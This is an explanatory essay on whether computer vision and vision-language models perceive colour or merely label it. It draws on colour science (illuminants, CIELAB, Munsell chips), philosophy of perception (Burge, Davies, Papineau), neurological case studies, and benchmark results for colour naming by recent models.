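# Do computer vision systems perceive colour or only label it?

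## Light, surfaces and colour words

Computer vision is the field that builds programs to extract information from images. Many recent programs answer questions in ordinary language, including questions about colour. If asked the colour of a strawberry in a photograph, such a program will normally answer "red". The answer is right, but it is much less clear how the program reached it, because it could have done so in at least three ways.

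A program that calls a strawberry red may have worked out that the fruit's skin reflects mostly long-wavelength light, and would do so under any lamp. It may instead have only matched the pixel values to the nearest colour word. Or it may have chosen "red" mainly because it recognised a strawberry and strawberries are usually red.

A program could reach the word "red" for a ripe strawberry in daylight by any of these routes. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs of everyday objects, turning a strawberry blue, for example, so that the word for the object's usual colour differed from the word for its colour in the picture. Recolouring cannot distinguish a program that recovers the surface colour from one that matches pixels to words, since both should answer "blue". An experimenter has to change the light to tell those two apart.

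### How a surface becomes three numbers

A matte surface reflects some fraction of the incoming light at each wavelength and absorbs the rest. This pattern of fractions is the surface's reflectance, called "surface colour" here, and it stays the same when the lighting changes. The light falling on the scene is the illuminant. The light that reaches the camera is the product of the illuminant and the reflectance at each wavelength. *The Colour Problem*, an introduction from Simon Fraser University's Computational Vision Lab, points out that an eye has no direct access to the illuminant and must somehow estimate it from the light that objects reflect. A camera must also estimate the illuminant from reflected light.

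The camera then throws away most of what arrives. It has three kinds of sensor, each responding to a broad band of wavelengths, and each sensor adds up everything in its band and reports a single number. In *Color Constancy by Reweighting Image Feature Maps* (2018), the reading of one sensor at one pixel takes this form, for matte surfaces under even light:

p = κ ∫ r(λ) ℓ(λ) s(λ) dλ

Here r is the reflectance at wavelength λ, ℓ is the illuminant, s is the sensor's sensitivity, and κ is a factor for the scene's geometry. Red, green and blue sensors give three such readings, which make up the pixel's RGB value.

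Many different spectra, called metamers, produce the same three readings. This limits what any three-sensor system can recover, including the human eye with its three types of cone. According to the Computational Vision Lab, a three-band image cannot reveal a surface's precise reflectance, and the most one can expect is a description in three numbers. Knowing the illuminant does not generally solve the problem, according to *Color Constancy by Learning to Predict Chromaticity from Luminance* (2015), because the summing has already lost the detail. For a person or a machine, "recovering the surface colour" can therefore only mean arriving at something like the three readings the surface would give under a standard white light.

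A program that looks at only one pixel cannot separate the colour of a surface from the colour of the light falling on it. The pixel's value in each of the three bands is the strength of the light multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. Grey paper that reflects half the light in every band, seen under a warm lamp that is strong in red and weak in blue, can therefore produce the same pixel as light brown paper under white light.

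| Scene | Surface (R, G, B) | Illuminant (R, G, B) | Pixel (R, G, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey paper, warm light | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 |
| Brown paper, white light | 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 |

The two pixels are identical, so inspecting one cannot reveal which sheet of paper it came from, even with a larger network or a better colour chart. Evidence about the lamp has to come from elsewhere, usually the rest of the picture. People are quite good at using such evidence to correct for the lighting, an ability known as colour constancy.

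The table multiplies three numbers by three numbers, whereas the formula multiplies whole spectra and then adds up the results. This shortcut is common but only approximate. Funt and Cardei (2000) note in *Computational Uses of Colour* that the illuminant cannot strictly be taken out of the integral as a single factor per channel, though the approximation works well for the narrowly tuned sensors in many cameras.

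Suppose, as a simplified case, that the red sensor responds equally to just two wavelengths and its reading is the average of the two. One paper reflects 0.5 of the light at both wavelengths; another reflects 0.8 at the first and 0.2 at the second. Under a light of strength 1.0 at both wavelengths, each paper gives a reading of 0.5. A second light has strengths 1.4 and 0.6, which still average 1.0, so the shortcut predicts no change. The first paper stays at 0.5, but the second, which used to match it, moves to (0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.62. No single multiplier for the red channel could produce both results.

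Real scenes also differ from the table because some surfaces are glossy and neighbouring objects light each other. Glossy surfaces reflect some light directly, without giving it their own colour. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) includes this light as a second term in the formula. On plastics, these highlights have roughly the colour of the lamp, which makes them a useful clue to the lighting. Funt and Cardei say that light from neighbouring objects easily makes up 15% of the light reaching a surface, enough to tint a white cup red or green in a photograph, though people seldom notice.

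Tests of colour judgment in current models often leave these complications out. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) generated their test images from three stored numbers per colour patch instead of a measured reflectance spectrum, which they list as a limitation. This shortcut probably does little harm when testing whether a model takes any account of the light, but it matters more when a score depends on small colour differences.

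### Four things that "colour" can mean

Much of the confusion about machines and colour comes from the different meanings of "colour". In computer vision, Funt and Cardei use the word only for the camera's RGB signal. They add that even this is not well defined, because two camera models give different signals for the same incoming light. The Computational Vision Lab treats colour as a perceptual experience, with no one-to-one link to the spectrum entering the eye. The CSS Working Group, which writes the rules for displaying colour on web pages, defines an object's colour as depending on both its reflectance and the light illuminating it. Under that definition, unlike the definition of surface colour given above, the grey paper changes colour when someone changes the lamp.

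All of these uses are valid, but they have to be kept apart. For the grey paper under the warm lamp, the pixel value is (0.5, 0.35, 0.2) and the surface colour is a neutral grey. How the paper looks depends on who is looking and at what. A person in the room will see it as close to grey, while a person who sees only a small patch cut from the photograph, on a white screen, will see light brown. As a colour word, "grey" fits the surface and "brown" fits the pixel, while a program that relied on the usual colour of paper would answer "white".

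A score on a colour test therefore depends on which of these the examiner treats as correct. If the answer key comes from pixel values, "grey" is marked wrong even though a person in the room would say the same, whereas if the key comes from the surface, "brown" is marked wrong. How the paper looks is the hardest of the four to apply to a machine. Researchers can compare a model's answers with people's reports of how something looks, but even a close match does not establish that anything looks any way to the model.

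### Numbers, chips and names

The values in the table are linear, so twice the light gives twice the number. Image files seldom store colour this way. Most use sRGB, the standard encoding for screens and the web, which is nonlinear and gives more of the available steps to dark tones, where the eye is sensitive to small changes. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the light brown pixel becomes (188, 160, 124), and the grey paper under white light becomes (188, 188, 188). The CSS Working Group notes that most RGB spaces are nonlinear in this way, so a program must undo the encoding before it can calculate correctly with light. Multiplying the stored file values to simulate a new lamp gives the wrong result.

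RGB values are also a poor guide to how different two colours look. A step of ten units may be obvious in one region and invisible in another. The International Commission on Illumination, or CIE, standardised the CIELAB colour space in 1976 to reduce this problem. CIELAB also uses three numbers. L* runs from black at 0 to white at 100, a* runs from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. According to CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2022), straight-line distance in this space gives roughly the relative size of a visible difference. That distance is the colour difference, written ΔE:

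ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

Distances in CIELAB match perceived colour differences imperfectly, particularly among blues and strongly saturated colours. CIEDE2000, the current colour-difference formula, keeps the CIELAB space and adds corrections for lightness, saturation and hue. Yue and colleagues note that researchers often treat a difference (ΔE) of about 1 as the smallest a person can notice under controlled viewing. This threshold is largely a convention, and later experiments with the 1976 formula put it nearer 2.3.

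CIELAB is a scale for comparing patches of light as a standard human observer would see them. Under white light the grey paper sits at about L* = 76, a* = 0, b* = 0. Under the warm lamp, with the same reference white, its pixel moves to about L* = 67, a* = 5, b* = 23. By the 1976 formula, ΔE between these two readings is about 25, many times the smallest noticeable difference, although the paper has not changed. ΔE is zero between the grey paper under the warm lamp and the brown paper under white light. Converting a pixel to CIELAB adds no information about the surface behind it.

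Researchers have long used Munsell chips for tests that need physical samples. The American painter Albert Munsell devised the system in the first decade of the twentieth century. It arranges coloured samples by hue, lightness and strength of colour, in steps meant to look even, and later versions are based on careful measurements of people's judgments. Laboratories have measured the chips, so each has known CIELAB coordinates. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses these coordinates as the perceptual reference against which it compares text-only models. A vision model receives only an image of a chip, and if that image is a plain square of a single colour, it contains no clue to the lighting. Such a test can show how a model names or orders colour values, but not whether it adjusts for the lighting.

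The best-known use of the chips is in the study of colour words. In 1969 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed that languages acquire their basic colour terms in a largely predictable order. A basic term is a plain, general word such as "red", as opposed to "light blue" or "carrot-coloured". In their scheme, every language has words for dark and light, the third term is red, and yellow or green comes next. English has eleven basic terms: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeated Berlin and Kay's naming experiment on five models with the original set of 330 chips. It describes the eleven categories as a universal human way of organising colour, which is a stronger claim than Berlin and Kay's scheme supports, since many languages have fewer terms.

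The eleven words are still a practical set of answers, and Yue and colleagues ask models to choose among them. But they are very coarse. An ordinary image file can store about 16.8 million different RGB values, so each word covers well over a million on average. Two colours can differ by a ΔE of 20 and both be "green", so a model could name every colour correctly and still be unable to tell those two greens apart.

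### Encoders and vision-language models

Most of the systems under test contain a vision encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. A typical encoder cuts the image into small squares, converts the pixel values in each square into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers that combine information from different squares. The encoder's internal settings start out random, and training adjusts them over millions of images or more until the output is useful for some task.

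Developers can train an encoder on several tasks. In the oldest approach, it learns to predict an object's category, such as "strawberry" or "fire engine". In another, which OpenAI's CLIP made popular in 2021, it learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. A third approach uses no words. The encoder receives two altered versions of one picture and learns to give them similar embeddings. The alterations often include random colour shifts, so the encoder does better at the task if it ignores some of the colour. This could teach it to produce stable embeddings when the lighting changes, or it could just teach it to neglect colour.

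None of these tasks supplies the correct surface colour or the colour of the light. If an encoder represents either, it is because doing so helped with categories, captions or matching pictures. Captions are also an uneven source of colour information, because people tend to mention a colour when it is unusual or helps to pick something out.

A vision-language model, or VLM, joins a vision encoder to a language model. The language model is trained first, by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast body of text. Developers then attach the encoder through a small network that converts its output into image tokens, units the language model can process alongside the words of a question. They train the combined system on captioned images and on questions with answers, and usually finish by tuning it towards replies that people or automatic graders prefer. The open models examined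 in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) follow this pattern. One joins its encoder to the Mistral language model, and another uses Google's Gemma 2.

Before the language model receives its first image, it has processed many sentences about red strawberries, yellow bananas and green grass. When it is then given a photograph of a strawberry, it can get the word "red" from the image or from what it learned from text. Lietzow and colleagues found that a small set of components in the later layers can supply "red" from this stored knowledge even when the strawberry in the picture is blue.

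## What separates perceiving a colour from labelling it

If a model calls a blue strawberry "blue", the colour in the picture has affected the answer, but whether the model perceived that colour depends on what "perceive" means. The word has at least three senses, and people who disagree about whether machines perceive colour often have different ones in mind.

In the weakest sense, a system perceives colour if changing only an object's colour changes what the system does. A machine that sorts green tomatoes from red ones has this ability, which can be called colour response.

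A more demanding sense of perceiving colour requires surface representation, meaning that some state inside the system stands for the colour of the surface rather than the light reaching the sensor, and that this state can be wrong. For example, someone looking at a grey sheet of paper under a yellowish lamp represents the surface correctly if they judge that the paper is grey and the lamp yellowish. If they judge that the paper is brown, they are still representing its surface colour, but incorrectly.

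Finally, perceiving a colour can mean having an experience of it, as a sighted person does when looking at something red. Most people probably have this sense in mind when they ask whether a machine really sees red.

### Three programs that only label

Three imaginary programs help show how much we can conclude from a test score. A name table gives each pixel value the nearest colour word. An object-colour guesser ignores the colour in the image. It recognises the object and answers with its memory colour, the colour such objects usually have. A constant answerer always gives the same answer, in this case "red". Here are their answers to four pictures.

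| Picture | Name table | Object-colour guesser | Constant answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red strawberry, white light | red | red | red |
| Strawberry recoloured blue | blue | red | red |
| Grey paper, warm lamp | brown | white | red |
| Plain green square | green | no object to go on | red |

The name table responds to colour, but only coarsely, since it gives two clearly different greens the same name. It also doesn't separate the colour of the lamp's light from the colour of the paper, and adding more entries would not fix this.

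The object-colour guesser does not respond to colour, but it would still do well on ordinary photographs, in which most strawberries are red and most grass is green. The constant answerer would score about 9% on a naming test that used the eleven basic colour terms equally often. By always answering "yes", it would score 70% on a yes-or-no test in which "yes" was right 70% of the time.

None of the three programs represents surface colour, so a score that one of them could reach is not evidence that a model represents it. A real model might also mix these methods, for instance by using stored knowledge for fruit and pixel values for plain squares. An experiment that rules out each program on a different set of pictures does not rule out such a mixture.

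### People who lose one ability and keep another

In people, perceiving colours and naming them usually go together, but brain damage can separate them. In *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming*, Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues (2019) studied RDS, a 54-year-old man who, after a stroke, could no longer read and struggled to name the colours he saw, a problem called colour anomia. The stroke had damaged colour areas on the left side of his brain and weakened the link between the colour areas on the right and the language system.

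RDS passed a standard test for colour blindness. A more sensitive test found some weakness in telling yellows from blues, but every colour in the main experiments was well above his detection threshold. He named the colours of 34 patches three times each. In two further tasks, he saw pairs of discs, with two colours on each disc. In one task he heard a colour word and chose the disc with that colour, and in the other he heard no word and chose the disc whose two colours belonged together, such as two blues rather than a brown and a red.

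| Task | RDS | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Naming black, white and grey patches | 83% | 98% |
| Naming patches of other colours | 34% | 93% |
| Choosing the disc with the named colour | 76% | 99% |
| Choosing the disc with two colours of one category | 80% | 90% |

The last two rows exclude trials that he could have solved using black, white or grey. Guessing would give 50% on both, so 76% is a poor score for a task that controls found trivial. His 80% for grouping was only slightly below the score of controls his own age and within the range of a younger group. He might have grouped the colours by silently naming them, but whether he got the name right on a trial did not predict whether he grouped the same colours correctly. He is only one patient, and his grouping was also slightly impaired, but a naming test alone would have badly underestimated his colour vision.

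RDS also used his knowledge of objects to find colour words. When shown a patch, he would say "this is the color of blood; it must be red". The object-colour guesser infers a colour from an object, such as a strawberry, whereas RDS started from a colour he could see and thought of an object that has it. A system's reliance on object knowledge therefore does not by itself show that it has ignored the colour in front of it.

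Other patients lose their colour vision through brain damage, a condition called cerebral achromatopsia, but can still use colour words correctly. *Colors in the mind's eye* (Bartolomeo, Liu and Spagna, 2023) describes Madame D, an amateur oil painter who saw the world as a dull grey after bleeding on both sides of her brain. She always answered correctly when her doctors asked about the usual colours of bananas, the sky and the French flag. Those answers could have come from verbal associations, so the doctors asked harder questions, such as whether spinach or bay leaves are the darker green. She got these right too, and said she could picture the colours vividly.

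Madame D's knowledge of colour went far beyond a list of words, but none of it depended on seeing colours at the time. Likewise, an examiner cannot learn what a language model gets from an image from its detailed knowledge of the shades of spinach.

Colour agnosia is nearly the reverse. Bartolomeo (2021), in *Color Vision Deficits*, describes patients who can name the colour of a card but say that a banana is blue, or use a brown pencil to colour in a drawing of an apple. He concludes that colour experience, colour naming and knowledge of object colours are at least three separable abilities.

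Grouping colours into categories may be a separate ability from telling them apart. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* reports that patients with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of what things are, could still tell similar colours apart but had trouble sorting clearly different ones into categories.

Achromatopsia is less clear-cut than Madame D's case suggests. In a meta-analysis that Bartolomeo reports, 49% of patients could name colours shown to them. Some were tested only with coloured objects, so they may have recognised each object by its shape and remembered its usual colour, as the object-colour guesser would.

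That explanation cannot cover a patient described in *The achromatic 'philosophical zombie', a syndrome of cerebral achromatopsia with color anopsognosia* (Carota and Calabrese, 2013). According to Discover magazine, he said he saw no colour at all, but when shown hundreds of plain circles in twelve colours, he named most of the colours correctly. Carota and Calabrese also found that he was more confident when he was right, so he could partly judge how well he was doing. If his report was accurate, he responded to colours and named them with little or no experience of colour.

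### Burge's argument from constancy

Surface representation is the sense of "perceiving colour" that experiments can test most easily, but it needs a criterion. In a 2010 book, the philosopher Tyler Burge proposed the perceptual constancies, which are the abilities to register a thing's size, shape or colour as the same while the stimulation of the senses changes. Davies (2018), in *Colour vision and seeing colours*, adopts this criterion for colour and quotes Burge's claim that constancies are "necessary and sufficient" for a sensory system to be a perceptual one.

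1. The same light can reach a sensor from different surfaces, depending on the illuminant.
2. If a system's responses simply follow that light, a description of which light triggers which response explains everything it does. A microbe that swims towards brightness is an example. Nothing in the explanation requires the microbe to be right or wrong about an object.
3. A system with colour constancy responds alike to one surface under different lights, and can respond differently to two surfaces that send it the same light. To explain this pattern, one has to mention the surface.
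4. Such a system can also be mistaken, as when it takes grey paper for brown.
5. A state that tracks something beyond the stimulus, and that can be right or wrong about it, represents that thing. Systems with constancy therefore perceive, and systems without it only register light.

By this standard, the name table registers colour but does not perceive it. Davies adds that researchers have found colour constancy in honeybees, goldfish, butterflies and hawkmoths, and apparently to some degree in every animal known to have colour vision. This makes constancy a plausible core of colour vision, although an ability that all these animals share need not be what defines colour vision.

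### Corrected thermostats and worlds without surfaces

An obvious objection to the argument is that a very simple device can achieve constancy. A thermostat on a sunny wall might read 24 degrees when the room is at 20. If an engineer adds a light sensor and a rule that subtracts four degrees in full sun, the output follows the temperature of the room rather than the wall. It can also be wrong, if somebody shines a lamp on the light sensor at night. The device seems to meet the criterion, yet few people would say that it perceives the temperature of the room.

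The name table can be improved in a similar way if the program first finds the brightest patch in the picture, treats it as white, and divides every pixel by it. If a white sheet lies beside the grey paper under the warm lamp, the sheet's pixel is (1.0, 0.7, 0.4) and the paper's is (0.5, 0.35, 0.2). Division gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the paper, and the program outputs "grey". The method fails if the brightest thing in view isn't white, such as a yellow book.

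A defender of Burge could say that two readings and a subtraction fully explain the thermostat, without mentioning representation. But a complete account of the brain would also consist of signals and the operations on them. Davies makes this point when answering the related objection that much of human colour constancy may come from simple adaptation in the retina. He replies that people judge surfaces reliably even when the light changes too fast for much adaptation, and that an ability can be representational even if many of the mechanisms behind it are not, as with reasoning or understanding speech. The second reply also defeats the argument that a neural network cannot represent surfaces because it only does arithmetic, but it gives no reason to deny representation to the corrected name table.

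Neither device seems to use its results as an animal does. Davies notes that perceptual representations guide an animal in finding food, shelter and mates, whereas the thermostat's corrected reading only switches a boiler. Such use is a reasonable requirement, but adding it means that constancy alone is not enough. Constancy is better evidence of surface representation when it holds in many kinds of scene, relies on more than one cue to the lighting, and produces results that other abilities use.

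Critics can also object that some cases of perception seem to involve no constancy. One of Davies's referees imagined a creature with eyes like ours in a world of coloured lights and no surfaces. It could tell the lights apart, and it seems odd to deny that it has colour vision. Davies answers that a creature with a visual system like ours would still have the ability for constancy, even if it never had a chance to use it. That reply works for a creature built like us, but not for one that evolved among the lights and never acquired the ability. Burge's criterion would count the latter as merely registering light.

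A real patient raises a similar difficulty. In *Color contrast processing in human striate cortex*, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz tested a man whose surgeons had removed the first visual area on the right side of his brain. He judged colours by wavelength alone and didn't use the contrast between a patch and its background, which people normally rely on for colour constancy. In this respect he was like a name table. Vision scientists would normally still credit him with colour vision, since the textbook standard, according to Davies, is the ability to tell wavelengths apart. Burge's followers would call this ability registration rather than perception. Both sides agree about what the man can do, so their dispute is partly about which ability should be called "perception".

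Some colour constancy can also occur without colour experience. MS, a patient with cerebral achromatopsia, showed evidence of colour constancy in matching tasks, according to *Discrimination of cone contrast changes as evidence for colour constancy* (1998). His constancy was incomplete. In *Chromatic edges, surfaces and constancies in cerebral achromatopsia* (2004), Kentridge, Heywood and Cowey concluded that he could no longer combine colour contrasts from edge to edge across a scene, and linked this loss to his lack of colour experience. Passing some constancy tests therefore wouldn't settle whether a machine has experiences.

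### Colour vision without categories

Davies argues that colour vision consists in constancy, and that constancy depends on being able to discriminate between surfaces and between lights. A creature could have those abilities and still not see colours as falling into categories such as "red", "green" and "blue". He concludes that categories are not part of colour vision.

He illustrates the possibility with two people, CAT and NONCAT, who can tell exactly the same shades apart. Both look at three shades, two reds followed by an orange, separated by equal, just noticeable steps. CAT, like most people, sees the middle shade as closer to the other red than to the orange. NONCAT sees the two steps as equal, and sees a rainbow as a smooth run of hues with no bands.

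There is some evidence that discrimination and categories can vary independently. Roberson and colleagues (2009), whom Davies cites, found that Korean speakers have three categories where English speakers have two, blue and green, but that both groups were about equally good at telling the shades apart. No known patient is quite like NONCAT. The closest Davies finds is MP, who matched coloured wools normally but called a bright red sample "light yellow" and ended up with all the wools in one pile when sorting them. But patients like her often still show the effect of categories in tasks that don't require sorting or naming. Davies's argument requires only that a NONCAT be possible, which is hard to deny. A model that uses colour words badly, or divides the spectrum in odd places, could still represent surface colours well.

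People can tell well over a million colours apart when the samples lie side by side, and most philosophers infer that people have over a million different conscious responses to colour. The philosopher David Papineau rejects this inference in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?* (2015). He suggests that people may have about a hundred responses to single surfaces, plus a separate ability to see that two adjacent surfaces differ, and perhaps which is redder or brighter. On this view, a pair of neighbouring shades of orange may look just like another pair slightly further along the scale.

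Papineau's main evidence is that people can reliably match only a few dozen colours when they see the samples one after the other. He accepts that poor memory could also explain this, and he offers the figure of a hundred only as an illustration. But patients with achromatopsia give some support to the idea that seeing a difference is a separate ability. *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour* describes one such patient, who can effortlessly see a figure that differs from its background only in colour but cannot tell the two colours apart.

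If Papineau is right, being able to tell two colours apart side by side does not show that a person or a model has a distinct representation of each. A program that subtracts one pixel's value from another's will outperform any human at spotting differences, without having to represent either colour as belonging to anything.

### The deflationary view

Some philosophers think these distinctions leave nothing further to explain. On this deflationary view, whose best-known defender is probably Daniel Dennett, perceiving a colour consists entirely of well-organised discrimination and response. Someone who can tell colours apart, allow for the lighting, remember and compare shades, be struck by a bright red and talk sensibly about all this is perceiving colour.

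Carota and Calabrese's patient named colours while reporting that he saw none. His case refutes a crude version of the view, on which good naming is enough for perceiving colour. It does not refute the full version, which considers how a person's responses are organised as a whole. The patient's report is itself a response, and a person with ordinary vision would not have made it, so his responses as a whole were not organised like that person's.

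The deflationary view helps in studying machines because it replaces an unanswerable question with many that can be answered. It also sets a high standard, since a model that names colours very well but fails to allow for the light has only part of the organisation. Opponents reply that even a complete list of a system's abilities leaves open whether it experiences anything. Cases of brain damage are unlikely to settle the dispute, because every patient who reports a loss of experience also behaves differently in some way.

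### A coin in a box

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, propose a test of whether a machine sees or only exploits surface cues. They begin with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of language are the limits of the world. They argue that a system can see only what its "language" can describe, and that a vision model's language consists of the features it has learned. They count a model as having truly seen a thing if it can reliably classify it when no local cue reveals the answer.

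Their analogy is a sealed box. If it holds water or ice, you can tell which by feeling the temperature from outside. If it holds a coin, no outside measurement will show which face is up, so you have to look. To make the idea exact, they define the "syntactic distance" between two objects as the smallest possible difference between the instructions that turn the first into the second and those that turn the second into the first. Turning water into ice takes cooling and the reverse takes heating, so the distance is positive. Turning a coin over takes the same flip both ways, so the distance is zero.

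Their visual coin is a black-and-white square outline in random black-and-white noise. The outline is complete in half the images and has one wrong pixel in the other half. Standard networks learned to tell the two apart almost perfectly in small images, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that size was 61 pixels across with 5,000 training images per class and 209 pixels with 40,000. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, failed at smaller sizes. ResNets that had to tell a complete square from pure noise stayed close to 100% at every size.

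The networks do fail, but the theory does not explain why. If the permitted instruction is "flip this pixel", any two black-and-white images of equal size are at distance zero, because flipping the pixels where they differ turns one into the other. This is true of a cat and a dog, and of the squares and pure noise that the networks easily separated. If the permitted instruction is instead "make this pixel black" or "make this pixel white", a complete square and the same square broken by one pixel are at distance one, by a theorem that Peng and colleagues themselves prove. So whether the distance is zero depends on the choice of instructions, and it does not separate the tasks that networks can do from those they cannot.

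Passing the test would not prove much either. The square is always in the same place, so a short program could compare each pixel of the outline with the next and report any mismatch. It would be right every time without seeing anything in an interesting sense. A failure is equally hard to interpret, because Peng and colleagues did not test people, who might well miss one wrong pixel among tens of thousands. In most of the experiments, the networks also received every image rescaled to 224 pixels across, so the gap shrank as the original image grew. Rescaling cannot fully explain the failures, though, since a small network that read the original pixels failed even earlier.

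Colour also raises a problem for the premise about language. If "language" means words, honeybees are counterexamples, and so is RDS, who could group colours he could not name. If it means any internal features, the claim is only that a system cannot see what it cannot represent, which nobody disputes.

The coin is still a good model for a colour test. Looking at one pixel of the grey paper is like feeling the outside of the box, and looking at the rest of the scene is like opening it.

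### What a test has to show

A test of colour response should change only the colour and keep everything else the same, including lightness, or a program that detects only shades of grey could pass. If each answer is correct equally often, a program that always gives the same answer will score no better than chance. Neither will a program that answers with the object's usual colour, provided the same object appears in every colour. A program that only looks up a name for each colour will pass unless some of the colour pairs share a name, such as two greens.

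A test of surface representation has to check both that the model gives the same answer for one surface under different lights, although the pixels change, and that it gives different answers for two different surfaces whose pixels match. All three labelling programs fail this test. The corrected name table passes whenever the brightest thing in view is white, so some scenes should contain nothing white. The test does not need to use colour names, since a system could represent surfaces accurately but name their colours badly.

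Davies would not accept even perfect answers as proof, because he thinks a system could respond correctly without representing anything. Researchers can partly address this objection in a neural network by looking for an internal state that tracks the surface as the light changes, then altering that state to see whether the answers change.

There is no agreed test for colour experience. A deflationist would require a system to have the full range of human abilities with colour, working together. Others would say that even matching those abilities perfectly would not settle whether the system experiences colour, as in the puzzle of two people who agree about every colour although red looks to one as green looks to the other. A model's answers to questions about its experience are weak evidence, because it has learned from many human descriptions of seeing red and could repeat them whether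 or not it sees anything.

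## Colour naming tests and what they show

The most direct way to test how a model responds to colours is to show it a colour and ask for the name. Researchers have long tested people this way. The experimenter shows one colour chip at a time, asks what colour it is, and writes the answer on a chart that arranges the chips by hue and lightness. Chips that share a name form a region on the chart, such as "green", with boundaries where the name changes.

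Berlin and Kay's 330 chips cover the outer surface of the Munsell system, according to *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*. Apart from the greys, most are therefore about as strongly coloured as their hue and lightness allow.

People disagree most when naming dull colours. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to name 18 colours in Kazakh, Russian or English, using any words they liked. For one saturated red, 94% of the answers were some kind of red, but for a duller, darkish yellow, only 4% were some kind of yellow. Many people preferred words like "brown", "mustard" and "beige" for such shades.

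People are also inconsistent with themselves. Parraga and Akbarinia (2016), in *NICE*, asked 17 English speakers to adjust a patch until it lay midway between two colour words. At medium lightness, one person's repeated settings for the boundary between red and orange had a standard deviation of nearly 13 ΔE, many times the smallest noticeable difference. Across all boundaries, settings varied slightly more between one person's attempts than between people. An answer key with a single correct word for every chip is therefore somewhat arbitrary near the boundaries.

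### Scores on the Munsell chips

For *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed the 330 chips to six fairly small open models and asked for a single basic colour word, without compounds or modifiers such as "light". They compared the models' answers with three keys. One came from Sturges and Whitfield's 1995 study of people and covered only 111 chips, all good examples of their category. The other two covered all 330 chips but came from formulas that turn any set of colour values into a colour word. The formulas are Parraga and Akbarinia's NICE and an older one by Benavente and colleagues.

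| Model | 111 chips, human key | 330 chips, NICE | 330 chips, Benavente |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V 9B | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| Molmo 7B | 98% | 82% | 83% |
| JanusPro 7B | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| MiniCPM V4.5 | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 65% | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives the accuracy on prototypical colours as 94–98%, which leaves out the two weakest models as well as the perfect score.

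Every model does worse on the full set, and Gomez-Villa and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with less typical colours. That may well be true, but the lower scores measure agreement with a formula, NICE, partly on chips that have no settled name. Parraga and Akbarinia could compare NICE with Berlin and Kay's results on only 210 chips, where it matched 206. For the other 120 or so, the answer key is simply NICE's output, so a model that answers "green" where NICE gives "blue" might still agree with half of human observers.

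### A name table takes the test

Both formulas implement the name table and contain no information about objects or lamps. Parraga and Akbarinia compared several such formulas on Sturges and Whitfield's 111 chips. Three of them, including NICE and Benavente's formula, matched all 111. An entry labelled "MacLaury's English Speaker", apparently one person's answers, matched 107. A formula can therefore get the same perfect score as GLM4.1V.

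Even a much cruder program does well. Suppose it stores one example of each basic colour term as L*, a* and b* values, chosen here for illustration:

| Word | L*, a*, b* | Word | L*, a*, b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 40, 60, 35 | purple | 40, 40, −40 |
| pink | 75, 30, 10 | brown | 35, 20, 30 |
| orange | 65, 40, 70 | grey | 50, 0, 0 |
| yellow | 80, 0, 80 | black | 15, 0, 0 |
| green | 50, −50, 20 | white | 95, 0, 0 |
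| blue | 50, −10, −40 | | |

For each new chip, the program calculates ΔE to all eleven examples with the 1976 formula and outputs the word for the nearest one. A strong red at (43, 64, 38) differs from the stored red by 3, 4 and 3, so ΔE is √(9 + 16 + 9) = 5.8. Here are the results for five chips.

| Chip | L*, a*, b* | Nearest word (ΔE) | Next nearest (ΔE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong red | 43, 64, 38 | red (5.8) | brown (45.4) |
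| Pink | 70, 35, 15 | pink (8.7) | brown (40.9) |
| Dark green | 42, −40, 18 | green (13.0) | grey (44.6) |
| Light green | 60, −48, 31 | green (15.0) | grey (58.0) |
| Light brown | 67, 5, 23 | grey (29.0) | pink (29.3) |

The program names the first four chips correctly and by wide margins. It gives both greens the same name, although they are 23.6 apart. It wrongly names the light brown chip "grey", because the chip is far from every stored example and "grey" is the closest match by only a small margin.

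A simple fix is to add a second example of brown at (65, 8, 25), which lowers ΔE to 4.1, and the program then outputs "brown". NICE avoids the problem by giving each word a region with its own size and shape instead of a single point. The added example improves the program's naming of chips but not its ability to recover surface colour, because the light brown chip has the same pixel values as the grey paper under the warm lamp, and the program now calls both brown.

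A high score on isolated colour chips rules out a system that always gives the same answer. It also rules out one that guesses colour from the object, since a plain square gives it no object to recognise. It can't rule out a table that maps pixel values to colour names, because the right answer for any chip depends only on the values in the image.

Yue and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading systems of April 2026. The models had to name the colours of eight patches on the ColorChecker, a standard card that photographers use to check colour. Under neutral light, the best of the eight models, GLM-4.5V, matched the answer key on three patches, and nearly every model missed the yellow, purple and brown ones.

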